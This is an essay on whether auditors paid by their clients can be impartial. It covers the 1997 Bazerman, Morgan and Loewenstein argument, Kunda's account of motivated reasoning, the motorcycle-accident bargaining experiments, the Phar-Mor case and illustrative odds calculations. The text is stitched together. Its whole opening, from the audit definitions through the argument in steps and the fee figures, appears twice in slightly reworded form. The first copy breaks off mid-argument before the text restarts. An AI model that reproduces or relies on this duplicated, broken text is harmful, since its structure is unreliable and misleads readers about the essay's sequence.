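# Unconscious bias in honest auditors who are paid by those they audit

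## Client-paid audits and the claim that honest auditors cannot be impartial

In a financial audit, accountants from outside a company examine its accounts and report on whether readers can rely on them. Managers write the accounts, and they usually have reasons to make the business look healthy, since their pay often depends on the profit they report. Shareholders, possible buyers of the shares, banks, suppliers who sell on credit and regulators all rely on the auditor to check figures that they cannot check themselves. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) explain in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that United States law requires every publicly traded company to undergo an outside audit and pay for it. The auditor is therefore paid by the company whose figures it has to judge, on behalf of people who are mostly strangers to it.

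In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), Max Bazerman, a professor of dispute resolution, Kimberly Morgan, a certified public accountant, and George Loewenstein, an economist, argued that even a completely honest auditor cannot be impartial when the client pays for the audit. They held that self-interest changes what auditors believe before they start writing their reports.

### What an auditor certifies, and for whom

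Accountants call a favourable verdict an unqualified, or clean, opinion. In it the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, results and cash flows. "Material" means large enough to matter to a reader. The current American wording comes from *AS 3101*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to supervise audit firms. The auditor addresses the report to the shareholders and the board of directors, and claims only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Auditors check only a sample of transactions. An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion must issue a qualified one (fair apart from a stated exception), an adverse one (not fair) or a disclaimer (no opinion).

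Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) are the American rules for what a company may count as income, cost, property or debt, and when. Many of them require the company to estimate amounts, such as how much of the money owed by customers it will collect.

Estimates leave room for disagreement, and the PCAOB expects auditors to find, in most audits, at least one matter that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment. In this report, "ambiguity" means that the evidence, or the standard that applies to it, has more than one defensible reading.

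When Bazerman and his co-authors wrote, a company's management hired the auditor, paid the fee and could dismiss the auditor at will. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed part of this under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In companies listed on a stock exchange, a committee of independent board members now appoints, retains and oversees the auditor and sets the auditor's compensation, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. Managers have lost the formal power to hire and fire the auditor, but the committee belongs to the company's own board and the company still pays. The audit is therefore still client-paid, meaning that the organisation under examination chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor.

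Auditors are nonetheless expected to be independent, which means forming and reporting judgments unaffected by the client's interests. Moore and colleagues point out that independence is the only reason to have outside auditors, since a company's internal auditors could otherwise do the same work. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Supreme Court in 1984, called the auditor a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public.

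### A false report and a slanted belief

Suppose a retail chain owes a wholesaler $2 million and has paid nothing for seven months. The wholesaler wants to record the debt at its full value. If the chain is failing, the proper figure is much lower, and so is the wholesaler's profit for the year. The auditor has a record of three missed instalments and a letter from a bank that is considering a new loan to the chain.

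One auditor reads the file, concludes that perhaps only a quarter of the debt will ever be paid, and signs a clean opinion anyway. This is deliberate misreporting, which means reporting something she believes to be false or unsupported. Another auditor reads the same file, gives more weight to the bank's letter than to the missed instalments, comes to believe that the debt is good, and signs. If the prospect of losing the client influenced his reading, he has a judgment bias, a slant in what he believes before he reports anything. Investors receive the same report and lose the same money in either case. But the first auditor knows she is lying, so conscience or the fear of a lawsuit may stop her, while the second sees nothing to resist because he believes his report is true.

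A bad audit can also have neither cause. An unbiased auditor may misread a file, do too little work, or be deceived by a forged letter. We can therefore infer little about the cause of an audit failure from its size.

Bazerman and colleagues contend that the accounting profession had guarded only against deliberate misreporting. The ethics code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main body, forbade members to "knowingly misrepresent facts". Bazerman and colleagues accept that some auditors do this, but they consider it a larger danger that auditors will misrepresent facts unknowingly.

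### The argument in steps

Bazerman and his co-authors did not number their premises, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. People who have a stake in a conclusion tend to interpret the evidence in its favour, more strongly as the stake grows, and they do not notice themselves doing so.
2. An auditor whom the client hires, pays and can dismiss has such a stake, and several features of the work strengthen the slant.
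3. Moral appeals, and threats of punishment that is distant and uncertain, cannot correct a slant that the auditor does not notice.
4. So long as those arrangements last, impartial auditing is impossible, however honest the auditors.

Psychologists call the tendency in the opening premise self-serving bias, which means judging what benefits oneself or one's side to be true or fair. Bazerman and his co-authors support it mainly with bargaining experiments built on a mock lawsuit, which they consider a close analogy to auditing.

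They then list five features that make matters worse, each of which the doubtful debt can illustrate. First, the victims are "statistical", because the auditor cannot tell which investors will lose if the debt goes bad, but he knows the wholesaler's finance director, who will suffer if he refuses to accept it. Second, refusal may lose him a friendship, the contract or his job within weeks, whereas the harm from a wrong approval comes later. Third, the relationship continues, and a client's condition usually worsens by small steps, so an auditor who accepted a debt five months overdue last year may find seven months unremarkable. Fourth, accounting standards are often flexible, so a favourable figure is easy to defend. Fifth, people are good at misleading themselves about trade-offs, so the auditor could believe that he had never weighed the client's business against the investors' money.

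Not all of these five features come from the client's power to hire and dismiss the auditor. Self-deception about trade-offs is a general human trait, and it largely restates the opening premise. An auditor appointed by a government agency would also face unknown victims, delayed harm and flexible standards. The client's power adds the auditor's stake in the outcome and the immediate loss from refusing the client. The conclusion is about present arrangements, so it depends on how much of the bias comes from that power, which the five features do not establish.

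Bazerman and his co-authors thought auditors' financial stake in keeping their clients was growing. Audit firms had typically billed junior staff at four times their cost, but by 1997 the ratio commonly fell below two, and sometimes below one when a rival was trying to take the account. Firms accepted unprofitable fees in the first year or two to win a client, which gave them a strong reason to keep that client for several more years. Partners who brought in too little revenue faced "retirement". Many audit clients also bought consulting from the same firm, often at a far better margin for the firm, and an unfavourable audit opinion put that business at risk too. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a statement to the SEC in 2000, Bazerman and Loewenstein said such services made up as much as 70 percent of revenue in some cases.

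In 2002, Bazerman and Loewenstein, writing with Don Moore, added a point that is not on the 1997 list. A summary by James Martin, an emeritus accounting professor, gives it under the heading "approval": self-serving bias grows when people endorse someone else's biased judgment that suits them. Auditors' work puts them in this position. For example, the wholesaler proposes the value of the debt, and the auditor only has to find it acceptable.

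The premise about penalties is the one I would expect an economist to attack.

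## Client-paid audits and the claim that honest auditors cannot be impartial

In a financial audit, accountants from outside a company examine its accounts and report on whether readers can rely on them. Managers write the accounts, and they usually have reasons to make the business look healthy, since their pay often depends on the profit they report. Current and potential shareholders, banks, suppliers who sell on credit and regulators all act on these figures and rely on the auditor to check them because they cannot do so themselves. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) explain in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that United States law requires every publicly traded company to undergo an outside audit and pay for it. The auditor is therefore paid by the company whose figures it must judge, and most of the people who depend on its work are strangers to it.

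In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) argued that even a completely honest auditor cannot be impartial when paid by the client. Max Bazerman was a professor of dispute resolution, Kimberly Morgan a certified public accountant and George Loewenstein an economist. They based their argument on psychology, claiming that self-interest changes what auditors believe before they start writing their report.

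### What an auditor certifies, and for whom

Accountants call a favourable audit opinion unqualified, or clean. In it, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, results and cash flows. "Material" means large enough to matter to a reader. The current American wording comes from *AS 3101*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to supervise audit firms. The auditor addresses the report to the shareholders and the board of directors, and claims only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Auditors work from samples rather than checking every transaction. An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion must issue a qualified one (fair apart from a stated exception), an adverse one (not fair) or a disclaimer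 (no opinion at all).

Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) are the American rules for what a company may count as income, cost, property or debt, and when. Many of them require estimates, such as how much of the money customers owe will be paid.

Estimates create ambiguity because auditors can defend more than one reading of the evidence or of the standard that applies to it. The PCAOB expects that in most audits, auditors will find at least one matter that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment.

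When Bazerman and his co-authors wrote, a company's management hired the auditor, paid the fee and could dismiss the auditor at will. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, changed part of this under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In a company listed on a stock exchange, a committee of independent board members is now responsible for the auditor. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* lists the committee's powers as appointment, compensation, retention and oversight. Managers have lost the formal power to hire and fire the auditor, but the committee is part of the company's own board. The audit is still client-paid, meaning that the organisation under examination chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor.

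Auditors are nonetheless expected to be independent, meaning able to form and report a judgment unaffected by the client's interests. Moore and colleagues point out that independence is the only reason to have outside auditors, since a company's internal auditors could otherwise do the same work. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Supreme Court in 1984, said that auditors perform a "public watchdog" function and owe their ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public.

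### A false report and a slanted belief

Suppose a retail chain owes a wholesaler $2 million and has paid nothing for seven months. The wholesaler wants to record the debt at its full value. If the chain is failing, the proper figure is much lower, which reduces the wholesaler's profit for the year. The auditor has a record of three missed instalments and a letter from a bank that is considering a new loan to the chain.

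One auditor reads the file, concludes that perhaps a quarter of the debt will ever be paid, and signs a clean opinion anyway. This is deliberate misreporting, because she reports something she believes to be false or unsupported. Another auditor reads the same file, gives the bank's letter a lot of weight and the missed instalments little, comes to believe that the debt is good, and signs. If the prospect of losing the client influenced his reading, he has a judgment bias, meaning that his beliefs were slanted before he reported anything. Investors get the same report and lose the same money in both cases. But the first auditor knows she is lying, so conscience or the fear of a lawsuit may stop her, while the second is unaware of any bias to resist.

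A bad audit can also have neither cause. An unbiased auditor may misread a file, do too little work, or be fooled by a forged letter. It is therefore hard to infer the cause of an audit failure from its size.

Bazerman and colleagues contend that the profession had guarded only against deliberate misreporting. The ethics code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national body, forbade members to "knowingly misrepresent facts". Bazerman and colleagues thought the larger danger was that auditors would misrepresent facts unknowingly, though they allowed that some deliberate misreporting may also happen.

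### The argument in steps

Bazerman and his co-authors did not number their premises, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. People who have a stake in a conclusion tend to interpret the evidence in its favour, more strongly as the stake grows, and they do not notice themselves doing so.
2. An auditor whom the client hires, pays and can dismiss has such a stake, and several features of the work strengthen the slant.
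3. Moral appeals, and threats of punishment that is distant and uncertain, cannot correct a slant that the auditor does not notice.
4. So long as those arrangements last, impartial auditing is impossible, however honest the auditors.

Psychologists call the tendency in the opening premise self-serving bias, which means judging as true or fair what benefits oneself or one's side. The 1997 article's main evidence for this bias comes from bargaining experiments based on a mock lawsuit, which its authors consider closely analogous to auditing.

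They then list five features that make the problem worse, and the doubtful debt shows how each would work. First, the victims are "statistical": the auditor cannot tell which investors will lose if the debt goes bad, but he knows the wholesaler's finance director, who will suffer if he refuses to accept it. Second, refusal may soon lose him a friendship, the contract or his job, whereas the harm from a wrong approval comes later. Third, the relationship is continuing, and a client's condition is likely to worsen by small steps, so an auditor who accepted a debt five months overdue last year may find seven months unremarkable. Fourth, accounting standards are often flexible, which makes a favourable figure easy to defend. Fifth, people are good at deceiving themselves about trade-offs, so the auditor could believe that he had never weighed the client's business against the investors' money.

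Not all five features come from the client's power to hire and dismiss the auditor. Self-deception about trade-offs is a trait of people in general, and it largely restates the opening premise. An auditor appointed by a government agency would also face unknown victims, delayed harm and flexible standards. The client's power adds the auditor's stake in the outcome and the immediate consequences of saying no. The conclusion concerns present arrangements, so it depends on how much of the bias comes from that power, and the five features do not show how much does.

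Bazerman and his co-authors thought that auditors' financial stake in keeping clients was growing. Audit firms had typically billed junior staff at four times their cost, but by 1997 the ratio commonly fell below two, and sometimes below one when a rival was trying to take the account. Firms often accepted unprofitable fees for the first year or two to win a client, which gave them a strong reason to keep it for several more. Partners who brought in too little revenue faced "retirement". Many clients also bought consulting from their audit firm, at a far better margin for the firm, and an unfavourable audit opinion put that business at risk too. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the SEC in 2000 that such services made up as much as 70 percent of revenue in some cases.

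Bazerman and Loewenstein published a later version of the argument with Don Moore in 2002, adding a point that is not in the 1997 list. James Martin, an emeritus accounting professor, summarises it under the heading "approval", reporting that self-serving bias grows when people endorse somebody else's biased judgment that matches their own. Auditors' work puts them in that position, because the wholesaler proposes the value of the debt and the auditor only has to find it acceptable.

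The premise about penalties is the easiest to attack. A fine for approving false accounts applies to honest and dishonest auditors alike, and an auditor who fears it has a reason to call the bank before trusting its letter, even if he doesn't suspect himself of bias. The 1997 wording allows for this because it covers only delayed and uncertain sanctions. Bazerman and Loewenstein dropped that qualification three years later, when they advised the SEC to forget about better training or stronger sanctions.

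### Phar-Mor

The 1997 article opens with the case of Phar-Mor, then the largest discount drugstore chain in the United States, which filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992. Its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had missed inflated inventory and other manipulations that overstated earnings by $985 million over three years. In February 1996 a federal jury found Coopers liable to a group of investors for fraud. The investors' lawyers portrayed Gregory Finerty, the partner in charge, as "hungry for business" after his firm denied him extra profit-sharing for selling too little. In 1989 he began selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president, Mickey Monus.

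The Phar-Mor case vividly illustrates a close relationship with a client, but it is poor evidence of unconscious bias. In *How to Steal $500 Million*, a documentary for the American television series *Frontline*, Gilmore, Judge and Solman (1994) reported that Phar-Mor's accountants hid a $12 million loss by dividing it among 129 stores and overstating the stock of each by about $93,000. The company's auditor, Coopers, had won the account with a very low bid and wanted to limit its costs. It checked the stock in only four of those stores and told Phar-Mor months ahead which four. A lawyer for Coopers replied that senior managers had consciously set out to fool the auditors. Monus denied wrongdoing, but a jury later convicted him on all 109 counts of an indictment for conspiracy, fraud and other offences (*U.S. v. Monus*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 1998).

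In *Edward J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Coopers & Lybrand* (1996), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania let most of the verdict against Coopers stand on the ground that the firm had been reckless. Coopers had claimed to follow professional auditing standards when it had not, and a proper audit would have exposed the fraud. The verdict did not amount to a finding that the auditors had lied about what they believed. The judge called the proof of fraud under state law "an exceedingly close question", and he dismissed the claims based on the accounts for 1984 to 1986 because there was no convincing evidence that those accounts were materially wrong.

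Recklessness fits the view of Bazerman and his co-authors that auditors rarely collude with clients, but it fits equally well with a firm that saved money on its checks and was fooled by a determined deceiver. The detail that best supports their account is that Coopers accepted the inflated stock figures year after year, although Phar-Mor's finance chief could not support them with documents. But they describe bias as tipping "marginal decisions" towards the client, and a hidden shortfall this large was far from marginal.

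### How much "impossible" claims

The 1997 article appeared in *Sloan Management Review* under the label "Opinion", and the strength of its claim varies. According to the summary beside the title, auditors "may find it psychologically impossible" to stay impartial. The body first states that audit failures are inevitable "even with the most honest auditors", but later that judgments are "likely" to lean towards the client and that auditors "may be unable" to overcome their biases. Bazerman also co-wrote the milder 2006 restatement, in which Moore and colleagues hold that most professionals are unaware of the pressures that gradually slant their conclusions.

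These formulations can be read as three different claims. Let *v* be the value a disinterested expert would put on the doubtful debt, and *a* the value the auditor accepts. The bias is *b* = *a* − *v*, which is positive when it favours the client.

- Every judgment is biased: *b* is above zero in each client-paid audit, without exception.
- Judgments are biased on average: the mean of *b* over many audits is above zero, although some auditors are fair and a few are harsh.
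- Some bias always remains: the mean of *b* can shrink with training, warnings or rewards for accuracy, but it never reaches zero while the client chooses and pays.

The article supports the claim that auditors paid by their clients are biased on average. The experiments behind that claim compare groups of people, and two groups can differ even if many people in each are fair. To justify the word "impossible", Bazerman and his co-authors need to show at least that some bias always remains. They have some evidence for this, since the experimenters tried several correctives and the bias persisted, but the failure of a few correctives doesn't show that all of them must fail. The article also doesn't establish that every individual judgment is biased. The inevitability of audit failures proves little, because some of the thousands of audits would fail even if no auditor were biased.

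Each claim calls for a different test. One demonstrably fair client-paid audit would refute the claim about every judgment, but such an audit is hard to identify because experts disagree about *v* wherever the accounts are ambiguous. The claim about averages avoids that difficulty. If two groups of auditors value the same debt and differ only in who hired them, *v* is the same for both, and any systematic gap between their figures measures the effect of who hired them. To test whether some bias always remains, researchers must add a corrective and see whether the gap closes, with enough participants to tell a small gap from none. The size of the gap matters as much as its existence. A bias that added one percent to the value of a doubtful debt would make perfect impartiality impossible, but it would hardly justify rebuilding the audit industry. Bazerman and his co-authors called for fundamental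 reform because they believed that the bias was powerful.

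## How a preferred conclusion changes the reading of ambiguous evidence

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a wish for one conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. An honest auditor's wish to keep the wholesaler as a client could slant his view of the retail chain's debt. Motivated reasoning is the usual explanation of self-serving bias, though not the only possible one.

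### From a wish to a belief that feels objective

The psychologist Ziva Kunda described this process in a review of the research, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. An auditor usually has both, since he wants to value the debt correctly and would also like it to be collectible.

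People reason differently when they want an accurate answer than when they want a particular one. In experiments, people who expected to justify their judgments, or who thought their judgments would affect somebody's life, relied less on first impressions of a person and less on ethnic stereotypes when grading essays. Kunda argues that people who want a particular conclusion use whichever beliefs and rules of inference seem most likely to produce it.

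People who want to be right can still want a particular conclusion. In a 1976 experiment that Kunda describes, subjects watched a taped discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to their prospective date than to the others and remembered more about them. They also liked their date better and rated them more favourably, and the extra attention did not account for the liking. Kunda's explanation is that the subjects wanted to know what their date was like and also hoped for someone pleasant. An auditor may likewise study a client's file carefully and still interpret it too favourably.

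In Kunda's account, a wish first affects what comes to mind. She and two colleagues led some subjects to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them to recall their own behaviour. Those led to value introversion recalled more introverted behaviour, and in another study such subjects recalled it faster. The auditor who hopes that the debt is good might similarly find it easier to recall late payers who recovered than late payers who went bankrupt. He may also gather evidence selectively, for instance by phoning the bank but not the chain's other suppliers. Kunda's review leaves out most research on which information people choose to look at, so her evidence applies to the phone calls only by analogy.

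The auditor may still come across unwelcome evidence and have to weigh it. Kunda argues that people's wishes influence which beliefs and rules they apply to evidence, and therefore how convincing they find it. The missed instalments are unwelcome, so the auditor asks whether the chain was changing its payment system or disputing a delivery. These are reasonable questions, but his reading becomes biased when he doesn't ask similar ones about the bank's letter, which doesn't commit the bank to anything.

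An auditor who prefers a conclusion also needs reasons for it. According to Kunda, people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. They do not notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. An auditor has to document his reasons anyway, and every fact in his working papers may be true. A reviewer can check those facts but will find it harder to notice the inquiries he never made.

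The need for a defensible case also limits how far people move towards the conclusion they want. In one experiment, people who had endorsed a law restricting free speech became less hostile to it than a comparison group, but they still opposed it. In another, extraverts who heard that introversion was beneficial rated themselves less extraverted than those who heard the reverse, but still considerably more extraverted than introverts rated themselves. If the chain had gone into liquidation, the auditor could hardly persuade himself that it would pay in full, however badly he needed the client.

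People can shift their judgments further toward a preferred conclusion when the question is more ambiguous. David Dunning and colleagues found that people were more likely to consider themselves above average on ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, than on traits with one clear meaning. The tendency shrank when the researchers asked them to use specific definitions.

### When a slant changes the opinion

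An illustration with invented numbers shows why this room matters so much. Let the question be whether the wholesaler's accounts overstate the debt by a material amount. The auditor starts with no view either way, so his odds of a misstatement are 1:1. He then finds five independent items of evidence. Three are adverse, and each is three times as likely to turn up if the accounts are wrong as if they are right, so each multiplies the odds by 3. Two are favourable, and each halves the odds. An unbiased reader ends with

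3 × 3 × 3 × ½ × ½ = 6.75

or odds of 6.75:1, which is a probability of 6.75 ÷ 7.75, about 87 percent.

Now suppose the auditor counts the adverse items at half strength. Because the factors multiply, this means taking the square root of their combined factor. The square root of 27 is about 5.2, and a quarter of that is 1.3, so he puts the odds of a misstatement at 1.3:1, a probability of 57 percent. He hasn't invented or omitted any evidence, but a probable misstatement now looks only slightly more likely than not.

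An auditor who claims reasonable assurance should not sign at 57 percent either. But he will see the question as a matter of judgment on which he might defer to the managers, and he needs little more evidence to be reassured. One more favourable item that halves the odds would bring him down to 39 percent, while an unbiased reader who saw the same item would still be at 77 percent.

With strong adverse evidence the same slant achieves almost nothing:

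| Each adverse item multiplies the odds by | Adverse items at full strength | Adverse items at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.75:1 (87%) | 1.3:1 (57%) |
| 30 | 6,750:1 (over 99.9%) | 41:1 (98%) |

To get from the bottom row back to 57 percent, the auditor would have to count the adverse items at about a sixth of their strength, which is much harder to defend to a colleague or to himself. When the evidence is ambiguous, a modest discount is enough to change the verdict, and it is easier to justify.

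When the auditor stops looking can matter as much as how he weighs each item. If he reads both favourable items and one adverse one, gives all three their full weight and then stops, his odds are 0.75:1, a probability of 43 percent. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues attributed most of the effect of directional goals to this kind of stopping. In their model, as Kunda describes it, people reason in much the same way whatever conclusion they want, but stop at different points.

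### The motorcycle-accident experiments

The bargaining experiments that the 1997 auditing article relied on come closest to direct observation of this process. Participants read a file about a traffic accident, and each had a stake in what it proved.

In the experiment described in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), two students received the same 27 pages of background facts, testimony and witness reports on a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had 30 minutes to agree on how much the defendant would pay. Every five minutes both made sealed offers, and if the offers overlapped they settled at the midpoint. Each five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the defendant had to pay the amount a judge had already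 set after reading the same materials. The students did not know that this amount was $30,560. The results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class, so the sums mattered to them.

Before bargaining, each student wrote down a guess at the judge's award and an opinion of what settlement would be fair. Students whose guesses were close to the actual award earned money or extra points. In the auditing article, Bazerman and colleagues add that participants knew the other side would not see their guesses and that the guesses could not influence the judge. A plaintiff therefore gained nothing by inflating the guess and risked losing the reward.

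Rewards of this kind are standard in experimental economics. Psychologists more often pay all their subjects the same amount. In a review of experiments on law and economics, McAdams (1998) points out that the two methods often produce different results. Because the accident experiments used such rewards, their results are harder to dismiss as careless answers.

Across the series, plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice those of defendants. Among the 26 pairs in the 1997 paper who went through the standard version, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783, about 70 percent of the actual award, and 35 percent of the pairs failed to settle. Across all 49 pairs in the paper, including some who received an extra instruction, the gap averaged $6,562 among those who settled and $41,800 among the ten who did not.

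*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested whether the students' bias arose while they read the file or only afterwards, when they made their guesses. Some students learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same stake in a favourable award by the time they guessed, so hope alone should have biased their guesses equally. But Bazerman and colleagues report that the bias was much smaller among students who learned their roles late, and that almost all of those pairs agreed quickly. Much of the bias must therefore have arisen during the reading.

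The researchers also gave students eight arguments for each side of the dispute and asked how important a neutral third party would consider each one. Students tended to rate the arguments for their own side as more convincing. This suggests that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, as Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, their review of the series.

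The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the comparison between early and late roles on computers in a laboratory. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) reports that pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often, as in the original, but the difference was substantially smaller. When they used Bayesian statistics to assess how believable the original effect was given the new data, they found that a model with no effect received most of the credibility. They also found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole link between knowing one's role early and failing to settle.

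Hippel and Hoeppner consider their replication successful, which seems generous, because analyzing how an effect comes about cannot remove doubt about whether it exists. The experiment supports the direction of the original result and the idea that weighing matters, but it gives good reason to doubt that the effect is as large as first reported. The original gap of $20,000 on a $30,000 award is therefore not a reliable guide to the size of the bias in auditing a doubtful debt.

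### Attempts to remove the bias

Bazerman and his co-authors were pessimistic in large part because the remedies they discussed had failed. They reported that paying participants for accurate predictions had no measurable effect, and neither did having them write an essay arguing for the other side. The researchers also described the bias to participants in detail and tested them to make sure they understood it. Participants then expected their opponents to be biased but believed that they themselves would not be.

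Bazerman and colleagues take these failures as clear proof that the bias is unconscious. The failures are strong evidence against deliberate exaggeration, provided that the participants cared about the reward, but weaker evidence that people cannot correct the bias. Kunda observes that wanting to be accurate helps only when people have a better way of reasoning and recognise it as better. A participant who already thinks he is being fair has no reason to change his reasoning when offered money, and may just go over the same arguments again.

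A different instruction worked in the 1997 study. The researchers told the remaining 23 pairs that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked each student to list some in theirs. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses averaged $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others. Ninety-six percent of these pairs settled, compared with 65 percent of the others, and their legal costs were half as high. Babcock and colleagues conclude that people neglect or discount evidence against themselves unless something makes them consciously attend to it.

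It is not obvious why listing weaknesses worked when writing an essay for the other side did not. Perhaps a student can write the essay as an exercise in advocacy without conceding anything, but has to concede something to list a weakness.

The auditing article appeared in the same year, and Loewenstein co-wrote both papers, but it describes only the remedies that failed in the follow-up experiments. Someone who read only that article would think the bias was harder to reduce than it proved to be. However, the successful remedy may not have removed the bias completely. Babcock and colleagues state that the judgments of students who listed weaknesses showed no self-serving bias, but the standard error of the remaining gap was $6,091, so the result is consistent with a true gap of zero or of $15,000. The study had too few pairs to show whether the remedy eliminated the bias or only greatly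 reduced it, and whether "impossible" is the right word depends on that difference.

All 98 participants were MBA students, but the evidence gives little reason to expect that experience protects professionals. Babcock and Loewenstein found a similar bias in judgments of fairness in negotiations between Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, and Babcock and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that experienced trial lawyers are susceptible too. They argue that experience would help only if people noticed their own bias and could then correct it. A lawyer who keeps losing can blame unfair judges instead of his own bias. An auditor may learn even less from experience, because if the retail chain happens to pay after all, nobody will tell him that he took too great a risk.

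A more serious difference from auditing is that nobody expects the plaintiff or the defendant to be neutral. The judge's job resembled an auditor's, but the judge had no stake. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues that comes somewhat closer to auditing. Participants took on roles in a case, learned that a judge had already decided it, and then gave their own verdicts on the evidence. Their verdicts leaned towards the side they represented, and their view of the evidence shifted to support that side. Like auditors, they were giving an opinion of the merits, but only experiments that vary who hired a professional put participants in an auditor's position.

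### Vague standards and other people's figures

Auditors face ambiguous rules as well as ambiguous evidence. Messick and Sentis showed in 1979 how self-interest can affect which rule people choose, in an experiment that Babcock and colleagues recount. Subjects heard that one worker had earned $25 for 7 hours and had to say what another should get for 10 hours. On average, subjects who had supposedly worked the 10 hours themselves thought $35.24 was fair, while those who had supposedly worked the 7 hours thought $30.29 was fair for the other person.

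Two principles are reasonable here. Equal hourly pay would give the second worker $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. People who benefited from equal hourly pay chose an amount close to $35.71, while the others chose one about halfway between the two figures. The groups differed by less than $5, and both stayed between $25 and $35.71.

Accounting standards vary in how much choice of this kind they leave. For decades, American rules required a company to record a lease much as if it had bought the asset on credit whenever the lease ran for at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life. Under the corresponding international standard, the test was whether the lease covered the "major part" of that life. If a lease runs for 78 percent, the old American rule leaves an auditor nothing to interpret, but under the international one a client can argue that "major part" means more than that.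 The drawback of a precise threshold is that a company can write a lease for 74 percent and stay outside the rule.

Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, tested how experienced auditors apply a vague standard. They varied the engagement risk, which is the danger that a particular client will expose the audit firm to lawsuits or damage its reputation. Auditors tended to allow the client's preferred aggressive accounting method when the risk was moderate and to require a conservative method when it was high. In both situations, the auditors interpreted the standard in a way that supported their choice.

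This fits Kunda's account well, and it also shows that an auditor's interests need not favour the client, since fear of a lawsuit pushed the interpretation the other way. But the pattern doesn't show whether the auditors believed their interpretations. An auditor who knowingly looks for a way to justify the convenient answer will make the same decision, and give the same reasons, as one whose reading of the standard has really changed. The accident experiments are better evidence on this question because they rewarded an accurate private guess.

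Gathering more information does not reliably resolve ambiguity. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured its own interest, and more complex background information strengthened this bias. An audit file can be very long, which can give an auditor more material to support a preferred conclusion.

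The 2002 version of the argument against client-paid audits also included the point that auditors approve figures that managers propose, and an earlier experiment suggests why that might matter. *Self-Interest and Fairness in Problems of Resource Allocation* (Diekmann, Samuels and colleagues, 1997) compared people who divided a resource between themselves and someone else with people who merely received a share. Those who made the division tended to choose equal shares. Those who were given the larger share were much more willing to find reasons why the inequality was fair. Taking more than an equal share looks greedy and has to be defended, whereas a person who is given more only has to accept it.

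In the case of the doubtful debt, suppose that any value from $500,000 to $2 million is defensible. An auditor who had to name his own figure might choose about $1.25 million, near the middle of the range. An auditor who receives draft accounts showing $2 million asks only whether that figure is defensible, and it is. Because the client proposes the figure first, it gets the top of the range even from an unbiased auditor. If people readily see an arrangement that suits them as fair when someone else has proposed it, the auditor may also come to believe that $2 million is the best estimate, and may accept figures somewhat beyond the range.

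The parallel with auditors is imperfect because people in the sharing experiment benefited directly from the division they approved, while an auditor benefits indirectly, by keeping the client.

### Different starting beliefs

Kunda begins her review with a long-standing objection to motivated reasoning, that people can reach self-serving conclusions without any wish to reach them. During the 1970s, psychologists pointed out that subjects' existing beliefs could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning. Someone who has usually done well in exams may blame a failure on bad luck because his record makes bad luck the likelier explanation. By the 1980s some theorists doubted that experiments could settle the matter, at least in research on how people explain successes and failures. Among them Kunda names Philip Tetlock, who later co-wrote the 2006 restatement of the case against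 auditor independence.

The invented numbers for the doubtful debt show how strong the objection is. An auditor might count every item at full strength but start with odds of misstatement of 1:5, because the wholesaler's accounts have been sound for years. The evidence multiplies his odds by the full 6.75, to 1.35:1, or 57 percent, which is the figure the biased auditor reached from a neutral start. Nobody could tell from their conclusions which auditor was biased. Asking how they rated each item would not always help either, since someone with good reason to trust a company also has good reason to suspect that a missed payment is a clerical slip.

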